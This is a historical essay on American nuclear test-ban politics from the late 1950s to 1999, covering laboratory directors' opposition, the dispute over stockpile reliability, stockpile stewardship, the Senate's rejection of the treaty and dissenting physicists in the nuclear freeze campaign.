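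Historians weigh these causes differently. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed Eisenhower, Bethe, Teller and others soon after the events for *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), saw American policy from 1945 on as torn between developing nuclear weapons and controlling them. On that view, the scientists' quarrel was one example of an ambivalence found throughout the government. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives most of the credit to the worldwide protest movement. He is surely right that without it Eisenhower would not have had to worry about how the United States looked to the world, or Dulles about its isolation. But the protest was loudest while testing continued, so it cannot by itself explain why testing stopped when it did.

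Benjamin Greene's *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007) fits the record of 1958 best. Greene argues that Eisenhower was interested in a ban early but was held back by the narrow range of scientists he heard from. This is largely compatible with Wittner's account and explains why the pressure took four years to work. It explains less about the years afterwards, when Eisenhower had ample advice but still got no treaty.

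Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) covers the Soviet side, which the American documents mostly leave out. He argues that Soviet scientists, in touch with Western colleagues through the Pugwash conferences and similar meetings, encouraged their government towards restraint. A ban needed the agreement of both governments, and a split in American laboratories could not change Khrushchev's mind. But the Soviet delegates in 1959 publicly defended their government's position on every disputed point, which is a reason not to expect too much from such contacts. Brown found them much more reasonable in private, where they even accepted the case for decoupling.

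Paul Rubinson is the most sceptical of the four about what scientists achieved. His work on the test ban treaty stresses how easily the government marginalised critics like Pauling, and how far the scientists who were heard had to argue in the language of national security. Testimony at the hearings supports his view. Brown and Bradbury argued that a well-armed country could safely accept the treaty while continuing to test, an argument they could hardly have made for a comprehensive ban. They supported the measure that harmed their institutions least. Once testing had moved underground and the strontium in milk began to fall, many of the people who had marched against the tests lost interest.

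## Laboratory directors against a comprehensive test ban, 1977 to 1999

Norris Bradbury supported the limited test ban treaty in 1963 while he was director of Los Alamos, so senators who voted for it had a serving laboratory director on their side. When President Jimmy Carter proposed a comprehensive test ban in 1977, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore both opposed it. Bradbury again supported a ban, but he had retired in 1970. Carter never concluded a treaty. Congress stopped American testing in 1992 without the laboratories' agreement, and the Clinton administration then spent billions of dollars a year to win their support.

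### Carter's shrinking ban

*Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard 2012), a Columbia University history thesis that draws on more than 75 newly declassified documents, traces Carter's test ban policy from its beginning. Four days after his inauguration in January 1977, Carter publicly called for a complete halt to nuclear explosions. He wanted a permanent ban, partly to slow the arms race and partly to discourage countries such as India and Pakistan from building weapons. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied within days that he was ready to cooperate.

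One early obstacle was the Soviet programme of "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for digging canals and recovering oil. Carter's arms control officials feared that an exemption for these would let the Soviet Union disguise weapons tests as engineering. Brezhnev conceded the point that November. By the end of the year American, Soviet and British negotiators had settled 90 to 95 per cent of the text. The long dispute over cheating had also eased. *Low Threshold Test Ban* (1987), an article in *International Security*, notes that the Soviet Union agreed in principle to unmanned seismic stations on its territory, after refusing for many years to allow any monitoring there.

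The laboratory directors, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, both answered a letter from Jack Kemp, a Republican congressman, in April 1977. That September they testified to Congress at hearings on two lesser treaties, which capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977) prints their replies to Kemp alongside their testimony. Inside the government, the Energy Department, which funded the laboratories, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff fought the comprehensive ban. They argued that American weapons would become unreliable and that the Soviet Union could still cheat.

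In May 1978 Carter gave up on a permanent ban and told his diplomats to negotiate one lasting at most five years. On 15 June Agnew and Batzel met him and objected to the shorter ban as well.

### The letter from three former insiders

Bradbury and two colleagues wrote to Carter on 15 August 1978, after reading in the Washington Post that opponents of the test ban were winning. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had consulted for Los Alamos since 1950, drafted the letter. Carson Mark, who had run the laboratory's theoretical division for 26 years, also signed. Hans Bethe endorsed the letter afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) printed the text in the October issue of its newsletter, headed *Sunset Law on Federal Employees* (1978).

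The signers asked a narrower question than the directors had. If nobody tries to improve the existing weapons, can inspection and repair keep them working without nuclear tests? They answered yes. Technicians already took warheads apart, examined the pieces, and fired complete weapons with inert material in place of the plutonium and uranium. When they found a fault, the laboratories had three remedies that needed no nuclear test:

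1. make the part again to exactly the original specification;
2. make it again with small changes, such as a better protective coating, after experienced people had reviewed them;
3. replace the nuclear explosive with another that had already passed its tests.

The signers conceded that the reliability of weapons would become uncertain if the laboratories kept making them lighter, cheaper or safer without testing the changes. They proposed that the laboratories stop making such improvements.

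Donald Kerr, the Energy Department official in charge of weapons, told reporters the opposite. He said that the United States would still need occasional tests under a ban, and that it had run more than a dozen in thirty years to check stockpile quality. When FAS telephoned to ask whether the country had required those tests, Kerr said that people had thought them necessary at the time. He admitted that a requirement for his agency might not have been one "for the country as a whole". His main worry was that people under pressure would put new designs or badly reasoned changes into the stockpile, which supports supervising the laboratories at least as much as it supports testing.

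Senator Edward Kennedy released the letter the day after Carter received it and accused Kerr of undercutting the president's policy. Kerr had not cleared his remarks with the White House. The episode did him no obvious harm, and the next year he succeeded Agnew as director of Los Alamos.

The letter's technical advice was hard to dismiss. Bradbury had directed Los Alamos for 25 years, longer than Agnew and Batzel together had run their laboratories. But the serving directors, unlike the signers, had to vouch for each warhead. A president who overruled them would take the blame if a weapon later proved faulty, and he couldn't easily share it with a retired physicist. The laboratories understood this advantage. Livermore managers later wrote that only "those few experts who are directly responsible for weapon certification" could judge what a safe programme required.

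### Did Agnew change Carter's mind?

In a 1981 interview with Los Alamos Science, the laboratory's magazine, Agnew claimed that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind. The dates only partly support this. Carter had already cut the proposed ban to five years in May, a month before the meeting. The United States shortened its proposal again after the meeting, to three years by September, and the two directors may well have contributed to that. But Carter kept negotiating for a ban on all explosions, however small, until he left office.

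The Joint Chiefs had more leverage than the directors because Carter was also negotiating SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, and could hardly get it through the Senate against the Chiefs' advice. The Norwegian historian Olav Njølstad, whose archival work Leonard summarises, argues that in the summer of 1978 Carter decided to hold back the test ban until the Senate had approved SALT II. The Senate never voted on SALT II, because Carter shelved it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the test ban remained on hold.

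In January 1979 Carter secretly offered the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, help with China's underground tests, without first telling the State Department. Leonard argues that this offer risked undermining the test ban talks, and that the 1978 changes to the proposal had already made the Soviet Union and India more distrustful.

Carter probably didn't finish the treaty more because of SALT II than because of anything Agnew said. The laboratories more plausibly caused it to be scaled back. The Energy Department based its case, and the Chiefs much of theirs, on what the weapons designers said about reliability. By the time Agnew and Batzel met Carter, he had been hearing their argument from others for more than a year. Their argument also made the test ban look like a second hard fight in the Senate, which was a reason to put SALT II first.

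### Why a small fault can matter

A modern warhead has two stages. The first, called the primary, is a fission bomb in which chemical explosives squeeze plutonium until a chain reaction starts. The chain reaction heats fusion fuel inside the primary. The fuel burns and gives off neutrons that split much more of the plutonium, a process called boosting. The energy from the boosted primary ignites the second stage, called the secondary, which supplies most of the explosive power.

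If boosting falls short, the primary may be too weak to ignite the secondary, and a warhead meant to yield hundreds of kilotons might produce only a few. According to the American Physical Society's summary of a National Academies review, a weak primary is the most likely nuclear failure in an old weapon. Most faults due to age appear in other parts that engineers can test fully under a ban.

The W80, a cruise missile warhead, had the kind of failure the designers feared. Los Alamos had tested its primary extensively without a nuclear explosion, including in extreme cold, and found no problems. But in a cold nuclear test in Nevada just before deployment, the primary produced a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to ignite the secondary. Los Alamos changed the design, and a second cold test succeeded. Years later, the laboratory's physicists still could not reproduce the failure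 on a computer from first principles.

### Two reports from one laboratory

In March 1987 Senator Kennedy and five congressmen led by Les Aspin asked Batzel to let one of his own physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether the stockpile needed nuclear tests. Kidder was already known as a sceptic. An earlier report had cited past warhead faults as an argument against a ban. Kidder replied in *Stockpile Reliability and Nuclear Test Bans* (1987) that three of those warheads had entered the stockpile without adequate tests. He wrote that the laboratories should identify and fix any such weapons that remained.

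Marsh (1993) notes in *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study for the Navy, that Batzel agreed to the request only on condition that Livermore submit a second report. Congress received both reports that October, each with Livermore's name on the cover. One was the insider's dissent that had been requested, and the other was a rebuttal from his managers.

In *Maintaining the US Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder (1987) reviewed the results of several classes of American tests and concluded that the stockpile was robust enough for the country to trust remanufactured warheads without test explosions. He also examined 14 designs that opponents of a ban often cited and found that the designs' problems had "little if any relevance" to the weapons of 1987.

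George Miller, Livermore's associate director for defence systems, and two colleagues wrote the opposing report, *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987). They counted 15 designs that had needed nuclear tests after deployment, about a third of those that had entered the stockpile since 1958. In three-quarters of these cases, they wrote, the laboratories had found the problem only because they were still testing. The 1978 letter had said that faults revealed by inspection almost never required a test. The three-quarters figure is a good answer to that claim, because inspection may not reveal the faults that do require one.

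The 15 cases are a mixed lot, though, as Miller and colleagues' own descriptions show.

| Warheads | What went wrong | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| W45, B28/W49, B43, W44, W50, B57, W59 | Radioactive ageing of a component; old W45s and B43s gave half the expected yield | One shared fault, which the laboratories had solved long before 1987 |
| W52 | A fraction of the expected yield | Los Alamos changed the explosive during the 1958–61 moratorium and deployed the warhead untested |
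| W47 | Corrosion, a jamming safety device, and weakness to nearby nuclear explosions | The moratorium had kept Livermore from testing a design that needed no such device |
| W79 | Livermore could not make one part in time | It knowingly deployed a less capable version |
| B61 | Sensitivity to cold | Los Alamos had also needed tests to fit a safer explosive |
| W80 | Primary failed in the cold | Found just before deployment |
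| W68 | Lower yield than expected | Livermore had rebuilt it with a new explosive because the old one was decomposing |
| W84 | Lower yield than expected | Many small changes between the development and production versions |
| An unnamed Livermore warhead | Possible safety fault | Secret; a test removed the concern |

Seven of the 15 designs had the same problem, which dated from the early 1960s. The W52 shows the danger of changing a weapon without testing it, which Bradbury and his colleagues had advised Carter against. The W79 never malfunctioned. So Kidder was mostly right that the list provided little evidence about whether properly tested weapons would last.

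Some later evidence also supports him. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories were free to test old weapons but rarely did. They fired about one stockpile weapon a year to confirm that it worked. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that all but two of these were new production units, and that no one attributed deviations in the test results to ageing.

### Can anyone build the same warhead twice?

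The W68 and the W84 are harder to explain away because they bear on Kidder's own remedy. If a warhead wears out under a test ban, the factory has to make it again. Miller and colleagues argued that an exact copy is impossible because suppliers go out of business, safety rules forbid old materials, and the people who knew the undocumented techniques retire.

Bradbury, Garwin and Mark had proposed storing scarce materials in advance and giving workers sealed suits where new rules forbade the old substances. Storage would not have worked for every material in the W68. One organic material had to be mixed on the spot, like epoxy glue, and its ingredients changed noticeably within two years even in a refrigerator. The W84's designers had judged every change between the development and production versions harmless. The relevant tests were only three years apart, and in 1987 Livermore still could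 not explain the drop in yield. The National Academies' finding is less reassuring here, because if the surprises came from manufacture and not from age, the next one would be expected in a remanufactured warhead.

But both warheads exploded. Livermore called the W68's yield acceptable, and a further test of the W84 showed that it was not close to failing. The two sides disagreed partly about what makes a weapon reliable. In 1990 the Energy Department reported that it could probably remanufacture most existing weapons but would need a nuclear test to "certify" each one. Marsh explains that certifying a warhead means stating its yield to within a small range. That precision may matter to a commander planning to destroy a missile silo, but a weapon whose yield falls outside the range can still deter an attack.

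Kidder's supporters also pointed to how well designers predicted the yields of new devices. Marsh thought the first tests of new primaries had gone so well that the weapons must tolerate small variations in manufacture. Miller and colleagues called this extremely misleading, because designers put "fat" into a first version and trim it later to fit the device to a missile. Marsh was not neutral, having attacked the laboratories' case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in the 1980s. The Livermore managers seem to have the better argument on this point, since a trimmed warhead has less margin for error than the first version tested.

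Their forecast about designers' judgement has proved less accurate. They warned that it might decay within three to five years without tests, as they believed it had during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The laboratories continued to vouch for the stockpile for some thirty years after the last American test. But they had far more money and computing power than anyone offered them in 1987, so their success does not show that a ban would have been safe without those resources.

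### What else the laboratories stood to lose

Reliability was only one reason for testing. Miller and colleagues also wanted to modernise the stockpile, expose military equipment to real nuclear explosions, and study new kinds of weapon, including lasers powered by a nuclear bomb. The United States averaged 20 tests a year in the 1970s and 1980s, according to a list that Norris and Cochran (1994) compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. In the last decade of testing, only about one test a year checked a stockpile weapon.

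Opposition to a 1987 compromise showed how much tests for purposes other than reliability mattered. *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) proposed allowing unlimited explosions below one kiloton at a special site, plus an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check reliability. This would have preserved roughly the existing number of reliability tests. Miller, Brown and a colleague opposed it, arguing that lowering the 150-kiloton limit at all was undesirable and that new test bans would distract from negotiated cuts in weapons.

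A committee advising the University of California, which managed both laboratories, also examined the question in 1987, after professors complained about the university's part in testing. It agreed with the laboratories that tests were needed. But it also acknowledged that the laboratories could design more durable warheads if the military made durability a high priority and accepted more weight and size for the same yield. The armed services had ranked size and weight second only to nuclear safety, which was part of the reason American warheads depended on testing.

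Kidder's main recommendation was a programme to prepare for a ban, and Marsh traces a 1988 law to that recommendation. The law required the Energy Department to keep up inspections and to secure the materials and people needed to remanufacture existing designs. In 1980 Carter had approved a different kind of preparation, a burst of extra tests before any ban took effect, but he never asked Congress to fund it. In both cases politicians were looking for terms on which the laboratories could manage without testing.

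### The 1992 moratorium

The laboratories lost their power to block limits on testing when the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1991 and France in April 1992, and the argument that the United States had to test to keep ahead of Moscow no longer persuaded many members of Congress. In the autumn of 1992 Congress attached a halt in testing to a spending bill for energy and water projects. President George H. W. Bush disliked the halt but signed the bill, which also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

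The law banned tests for nine months, until July 1993. After that it allowed at most 15 over four fiscal years, mainly to fit modern safety features. It permitted one reliability test in each annual reporting period if the president declared it vital and Congress did not object. From 30 September 1996 it banned all tests unless another country tested. Marsh noticed that the safety tests were less useful than they looked, because the law allowed them only for warheads that would still be in service in 1996, so the armed services would first have to agree to deploy the improved versions. President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, and the laboratories carried out none of the 15 tests.

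After the 1992 law, the directors had to persuade a president to resume testing, whereas before it a president who wanted a ban had to overrule them. No director had to change his mind for the law to have this effect. But Clinton still wanted a treaty, which needed the votes of 67 senators, and they might ask the directors what they thought.

### Paying for consent

Congress set up the stockpile stewardship programme in 1993 to maintain the weapons without nuclear tests. The laboratories would inspect old warheads more closely, simulate them on much faster computers, and study the physics in new machines. Livermore would get the National Ignition Facility, an enormous laser for fusion experiments, and Los Alamos would get an X-ray machine for photographing mock implosions. Miller and colleagues had asked for much the same tools in 1987, when they wanted better computers, better implosion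 experiments and a fusion facility. They had insisted that such tools could supplement nuclear tests but never replace them.

By 1995 the remaining dispute was over very small tests. The Pentagon and the laboratories wanted the treaty to permit some, possibly up to 500 tons of explosive power. The government asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise it on secret matters, to study the question. The physicist Sidney Drell led the study, whose members included Garwin and several veteran designers from the laboratories. Their report, *Nuclear Testing*, concluded in August 1995 that the United States could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. It also concluded that 500-ton tests would help in the long run only if they continued indefinitely, and the treaty would then no longer be a comprehensive ban. The members thought stewardship was a better use of effort.

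A week or so later Clinton endorsed a ban on tests of any yield, and said the directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the arsenal without testing. He attached safeguards, as Kennedy had in 1963, including a promise to consider leaving the treaty if his advisers could no longer vouch for a critical weapon. In September he confirmed that all three laboratories would stay open for weapons work, although an outside panel had suggested that year that Livermore hand its design work to Los Alamos. On 24 September 1996 he became the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

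The Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico organisation that campaigns against the laboratories' weapons work, put stewardship at $4.5 billion a year in 1997, plus $1.5 billion for managing waste. It compared the total with a Cold War average of $3.7 billion in the same dollars, waste included. If these figures are right, the country was spending about 60 per cent more on weapons, without being able to test them, than it had spent designing, testing and building them during the Cold War.

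Some supporters of a ban thought the laboratories had gained too much. The Study Group's *No Serious Problems* (1995) argued that the laboratories had test-fired most or all current designs as production weapons, so reliability would be a worry only in the distant future. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* proposed cutting controversial projects that survived only because stewardship had become so loosely defined. Kidder, whose report had led to the first readiness law, also found serious flaws in stewardship, the far larger programme that succeeded it. In a 1997 article in Nature, which FAS's *Reports by Ray Kidder* summarises, he argued that remanufacturing proven weapons had significant advantages over the government's plans.

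The directors probably did not change their opinions only because of the money. Computers had improved greatly since 1987, the Soviet Union was gone, and nobody was ordering new warheads. A director who held out in 1978 could also expect to keep testing, whereas one who held out in 1995 could expect a moratorium and a smaller budget. Still, officials in Washington knew that paying weapons scientists could have political effects. Marsh observed in 1993 that an international centre that funded peaceful work for Russian weapons scientists was helping to reduce the pressure from their laboratories to resume testing.

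### The Senate vote of 1999

The Senate took up the treaty in October 1999, after the Republican leadership had delayed it for two years and then allowed less than two weeks to consider it. The directors of all three weapons laboratories appeared before the Armed Services Committee on 7 October. John Browne of Los Alamos and Bruce Tarter of Livermore thought that stewardship had a good chance of working if Congress funded it fully every year. Paul Robinson of Sandia was more doubtful and told the senators that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty. The next day the three said in a joint statement that they were confident a fully supported programme could maintain the deterrent, that nobody could guarantee it for ever, and that a president could always withdraw from the treaty.

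Agnew and Batzel had told a president that even five years was too long. The money had bought a public assurance from their successors that they could work under a permanent ban. But the successors attached a condition to each reassurance, and opponents quoted the conditions. Stewardship also gave opponents an argument, because its most important machines were years from completion and a cautious senator could reasonably ask to see them work before voting.

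On 13 October the treaty got 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with 51 against. The debate focused on reliability, verification and whether a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Party loyalty probably mattered more than any of these issues. Only four Republicans voted yes, eight months after most of their party had voted to remove Clinton from office. More favorable testimony from the laboratory directors might have won over a few more senators, but probably not the 19 the treaty still needed.

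The directors' conditional support was enough for Clinton in 1995, because he already wanted a ban and only needed to know that they would not fight him. It did much less to persuade senators in 1999 who were looking for a reason to vote no. By then the administration had little left to offer the laboratories for a stronger endorsement. Their budgets had never depended on ratification, and Congress kept funding stewardship after the Senate rejected the treaty.

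## Dissenting physicists and a united arms industry in the freeze campaign

A comprehensive test ban would have stopped nuclear testing, on which the American weapons industry depended. The nuclear freeze, the main demand of peace campaigners in the early 1980s, would have stopped production and deployment as well. The laboratory directors had opposed even a five-year test ban and were never likely to accept a freeze, and the companies that built the missiles had at least as much to lose. Campaigners therefore had to rely on individual physicists, who gave the campaign some authority and revealed a good deal about how the laboratories worked. But much of what they revealed came out after the freeze had won its biggest votes.

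### The freeze in outline

In December 1979, Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed to a meeting of peace groups that they ask both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Several of the groups were already asking the United States to stop unilaterally. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the demand included the Soviet Union. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which four organisations published in April 1980, argued that a freeze would preserve the existing balance between the two arsenals and make deep cuts possible later. Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups, then the wider public, and finally to bring the issue into elections. Their plan did not include dividing the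 weapons industry.

The campaign grew quickly. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze, and on 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which held about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the ten states and in all but three of the localities. In five polls in 1983, an average of 72 per cent supported the freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

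California's vote was closer, with Proposition 12 passing by 52.3 per cent to 47.7, according to the official record of the *Bilateral Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative* (1982). Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12* explains that the measure required the governor to send a letter proposing a freeze to the secretaries of defence and state and to every member of Congress. The recipients did not have to act on it.

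The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983, and the Republican Senate defeated a similar one. Even if the Senate had agreed, the resolution could only have urged the president to negotiate a freeze, which Reagan did not want. Votes on funding had more force. In December 1982 Congress held up funds for producing the MX, a large new land-based missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the freeze campaign for this and claim that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. But Congress had only delayed the missile, and many members also disliked the plan for where to put it.

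### Contractors and other businesses

Hundreds of national organisations endorsed the freeze. Wittner names churches, nurses, teachers, mayors, 25 national unions and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, but no weapons contractor. His list is a selection, so it does not prove that no contractor endorsed the freeze. But an endorsement from Boeing or Lockheed would have been surprising, and Wittner, who sympathised with the campaign, would have had good reason to report it.

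The contractors' silence is weak evidence of what their executives thought, because their one customer, the government, was fighting the freeze for them. In 1982 Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies, and told them to travel around the country speaking against the freeze. *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* calls this group the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. Reagan warned Californians that a freeze would expose the country to "nuclear blackmail" and later told reporters that foreign agents had helped to instigate the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control.

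Some business people did campaign for the freeze. Harold Willens, who thought up Proposition 12, was chairman of the Factory Equipment Corporation in Los Angeles. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* reports that the proposition's backers collected more than 600,000 signatures, nearly twice as many as they needed. Willens had also helped found a group of business executives against the Vietnam War. SourceWatch's *Harold Willens* reproduces an obituary in which he recalls with delight that President Johnson could not dismiss the group as "softheaded".

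Willens gave the freeze the same respectability, but he was not a weapons contractor, so he had no weapons orders to lose by campaigning. He also could not tell a senator from experience how inspectors might check that a missile factory had stopped work. Someone from a contractor could have, and this would have been useful because a freeze covered production as well as testing, and seismographs cannot detect production.

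The unions were the closest thing to a split within the arms industry. Wittner describes organised labour as rather hawkish for most of the Cold War, and the AFL-CIO's members included machinists who built military aircraft and missiles. The federation's support made it harder to present the freeze as an attack on working people's jobs, but it did not show whether a freeze would be safe for the country.

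### Physicists outside the laboratories

Campaigners turned to physicists who did not work for the laboratories. Owen Chamberlain, a Nobel laureate, signed the official ballot argument for Proposition 12. Feiveson and von Hippel (1983) made a more technical case in Physics Today, a magazine that most American physicists received. They concentrated on counterforce weapons, which are accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before it can launch them. The United States and the Soviet Union were both improving these weapons, and each improvement gave the other side a stronger reason to strike first in a crisis. A freeze would stop this, which would serve both countries' interests. This was a direct answer to Reagan's claim that a freeze would leave the United States vulnerable.

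Richard Garwin, who had drafted the 1978 letter to Carter, was hard to accuse of ignorance or squeamishness. Jeanloz (2025), in *Richard L. Garwin (1928-2025)*, credits him with designing the hydrogen device that the United States exploded in 1952, when he was 24. Garwin joined IBM that year and stayed for most of his career, so no laboratory director controlled his salary. In a 1984 interview quoted by the American Institute of Physics, he said the world would be better if the hydrogen bomb had never existed, but that he had expected it to be a deterrent.

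Hans Bethe was a less predictable ally. He had endorsed the 1978 letter, but a year later he sided with the government when the Energy Department sued to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who wrote the article, recalls in his introduction to *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that the judge who blocked publication cited Bethe's affidavit and his standing among scientists. Two Livermore physicists, Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt, gave affidavits for the magazine. All three men wanted limits on testing but disagreed about how much the public should know.

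The campaign's most effective experts may have been doctors rather than physicists. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review in MIT Technology Review of Hugh Gusterson's book on Livermore, argues that doctors helped lead the movement because they could describe in detail what a typical bomb would do to human bodies. The doctors did not need anyone in the weapons industry to confirm this.

### A critic inside Livermore

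DeWitt, a theorist who studied dense, electrically charged gases, wrote about the laboratories as an insider. He had been at Livermore for 26 years and still worked there when Physics Today published his case for a comprehensive test ban in August 1983, alongside an article opposing one. DeWitt (1983) argued that the laboratories bore "a heavy responsibility" for an arms race in which each superpower was chasing an illusory superiority.

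The laboratories maintained that they only carried out national policy and told politicians the scientific facts. DeWitt replied that they lobbied, and he listed their interventions from Teller's visit to Eisenhower in 1957 to Agnew and Batzel's visit to Carter in 1978. He also quoted Major General William Hoover, who directed the Energy Department's Office of Military Application. Hoover had half-jokingly told a friendly House subcommittee that the weapons complex was like a corporation, with about 35,000 employees, a "product line" of warheads and the subcommittee members as its board. He said its investment strategy was to have more underground tests and about 15 per cent more research staff than a couple of years before.

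DeWitt's argument about design was more original. During the twenty years that a comprehensive test ban had been an official American goal, the laboratories had designed warheads so efficient and delicate that, by their own account, nobody could reliably build them again without testing. DeWitt thought the designers had never taken the prospect of a ban seriously enough to prepare for it. A 1980 Livermore report even expressed concern that heavier, cruder Soviet warheads might last better under a ban. DeWitt expected new weapons to cause the same difficulty. Teller was promoting an X-ray laser, which would use the energy of a nuclear explosion to fire beams at Soviet missiles. Developing it would take years or decades of tests, during which a test ban would be impossible.

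The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing secret documents, had written that the Soviet Union was believed to have broken the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests as many as 11 times since 1978. DeWitt quoted a letter in which Michael May, a senior Livermore official, wrote that classified documents showed no evidence of cheating. DeWitt added that people in the laboratories were honest and did not believe the story, which he attributed to officials in Washington. Only an insider could easily have provided this information, which in this case favoured DeWitt's employers.

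DeWitt's evidence supports his claim about testing better than his claim about the arms race. The armed services asked for the warheads, Congress paid for them, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons for building more. He also took Agnew's word for the effect of the 1978 meeting. He mentioned that classified features of current designs had convinced his colleagues that remanufactured bombs would need tests, but because of secrecy he could only ask for qualified outsiders to examine them. Readers without a clearance could see that the experts disagreed but had little way to tell who was right.

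### What speaking out cost

*Hugh Edgar DeWitt* (Gould 2014), an obituary signed by five physicists, says that DeWitt "paid a heavy price at Livermore" for helping The Progressive and for his other public stands, but it gives no details. Livermore did not dismiss him. He stayed until he retired in 1996, after more than 39 years, and kept a visiting position afterwards.

In the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1989), the science reporter Deborah Blum told the story of Roy Woodruff, who was in charge of Livermore's nuclear weapons research. In late 1983 someone leaked him a letter in which Teller assured the White House science adviser that the X-ray laser had reached its "engineering phase". The laser had not reached that phase, and there was still no working version in 1989. Woodruff complained to Teller and to Batzel, and by his own account Batzel stopped him from sending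 a correction. A year later he saw two more of Teller's letters. In one, Teller told an arms negotiator that a single laser the size of an executive's desk might destroy a whole field of Soviet missiles. Batzel again refused to let Woodruff reply, and in October 1985 Woodruff resigned his post and moved to a research job.

Woodruff believed that managers then harassed him. Hardman's partisan essay *UC Berkeley* (2016) reports that they put him in a "windowless cubbyhole". He later regained a senior position, but in 1988 he told the Los Angeles Times that he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him, and he had put his house up for sale in case he had to leave. That week Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore. *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Herrington favoured free expression within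 the laboratory but not scientists "going public on opposite sides" if it might damage the laboratory. He also complained that opponents of missile defence were using Woodruff.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that much of what Teller had said matched the early optimism of others on the project, though some of his predictions went well beyond it. Hardman adds that five of the eight scientists interviewed for the audit later said it had misrepresented them, and that one of the three auditors took a better-paid job at Livermore.

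Woodruff's complaint would have been very useful to the freeze campaign in 1983 or 1984, when Reagan was presenting missile defence as a better answer to nuclear war than a freeze. But he pursued it through official channels, and the public heard of it only in 1987, after a group opposed to missile defence released the details. DeWitt acted sooner, and Gould credits him with making sure that officials knew about the deceptive claims from Livermore. But this did little for the campaign while officials preferred Teller's version.

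### Why so few colleagues joined them

José Fulco, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, counted only "a handful" of strong dissenters among more than two thousand scientific and technical staff at the laboratories. Fear of managers may be one reason there were so few. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco, found other reasons when he moved to the town of Livermore in 1987 to study the people who designed the bombs.

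Their politics were more varied than he might have expected. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports his finding that about three-quarters were active Christians and a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Many believed that their weapons deterred war so well that nobody would ever use them, and so considered their work more defensible than making napalm. They also liked the work because they had good equipment, clever colleagues and steady funding, and did not have to compete for grants or tenure.

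The laboratory's routines reinforced these beliefs. Security rules discouraged scientists from attending peace meetings and kept them from discussing their work even with their spouses. Gusterson saw nuclear tests as rites of passage. A young designer whose difficult test succeeded had proved himself to his colleagues and learned from experience that people could control nuclear weapons. Scientists who became absorbed in technical problems rarely dwelt on the victims. One man who witnessed an open-air explosion was so frightened that he wet himself, and he eventually gave up weapons work.

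Donald King, an administrator who left one of the laboratories and joined the anti-nuclear movement, had a simpler explanation. In a passage of Gusterson's book that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces, King says most employees needed a job, got a well-paid one and never thought much about its morality. King had changed sides, so he may have been harsh on those who stayed. Gusterson liked the scientists he studied, and the MIT Technology Review critic thought this made him too reluctant to judge them.

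If Gusterson is right, moral protest was a poor way to recruit insiders. Police arrested more than a thousand demonstrators at Livermore's gates in 1982, and local churches condemned the laboratory. This hurt some of the Christian scientists badly, but they already had a moral argument for their work. DeWitt and Woodruff broke with their managers because they thought the laboratory was misleading the government, which violated standards that their colleagues also claimed to hold.

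### The university that managed the laboratories

The University of California, which appointed the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos, was the one institution close to the industry that might have taken the dissenters' side. In 1978 a university committee recommended keeping the management contract, but most members supported this only if the university created a board of overseers to supervise the laboratories much more closely. Fulco reports that an Energy Department official, a former laboratory employee, wrote back questioning whether the arrangement could continue. The university, which Fulco thinks took this as a threat to end the contract, did not create the board.

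In 1982, at the height of the freeze campaign, Kidder asked the university's scientific advisory committee to settle whether the stockpile needed nuclear tests. After months of prodding, the university refused to authorise a study. DeWitt concluded that the university found the question too close to national policy. A neutral technical finding that year would have helped the campaign more than additional signatures, because it would have come from the laboratories' own manager.

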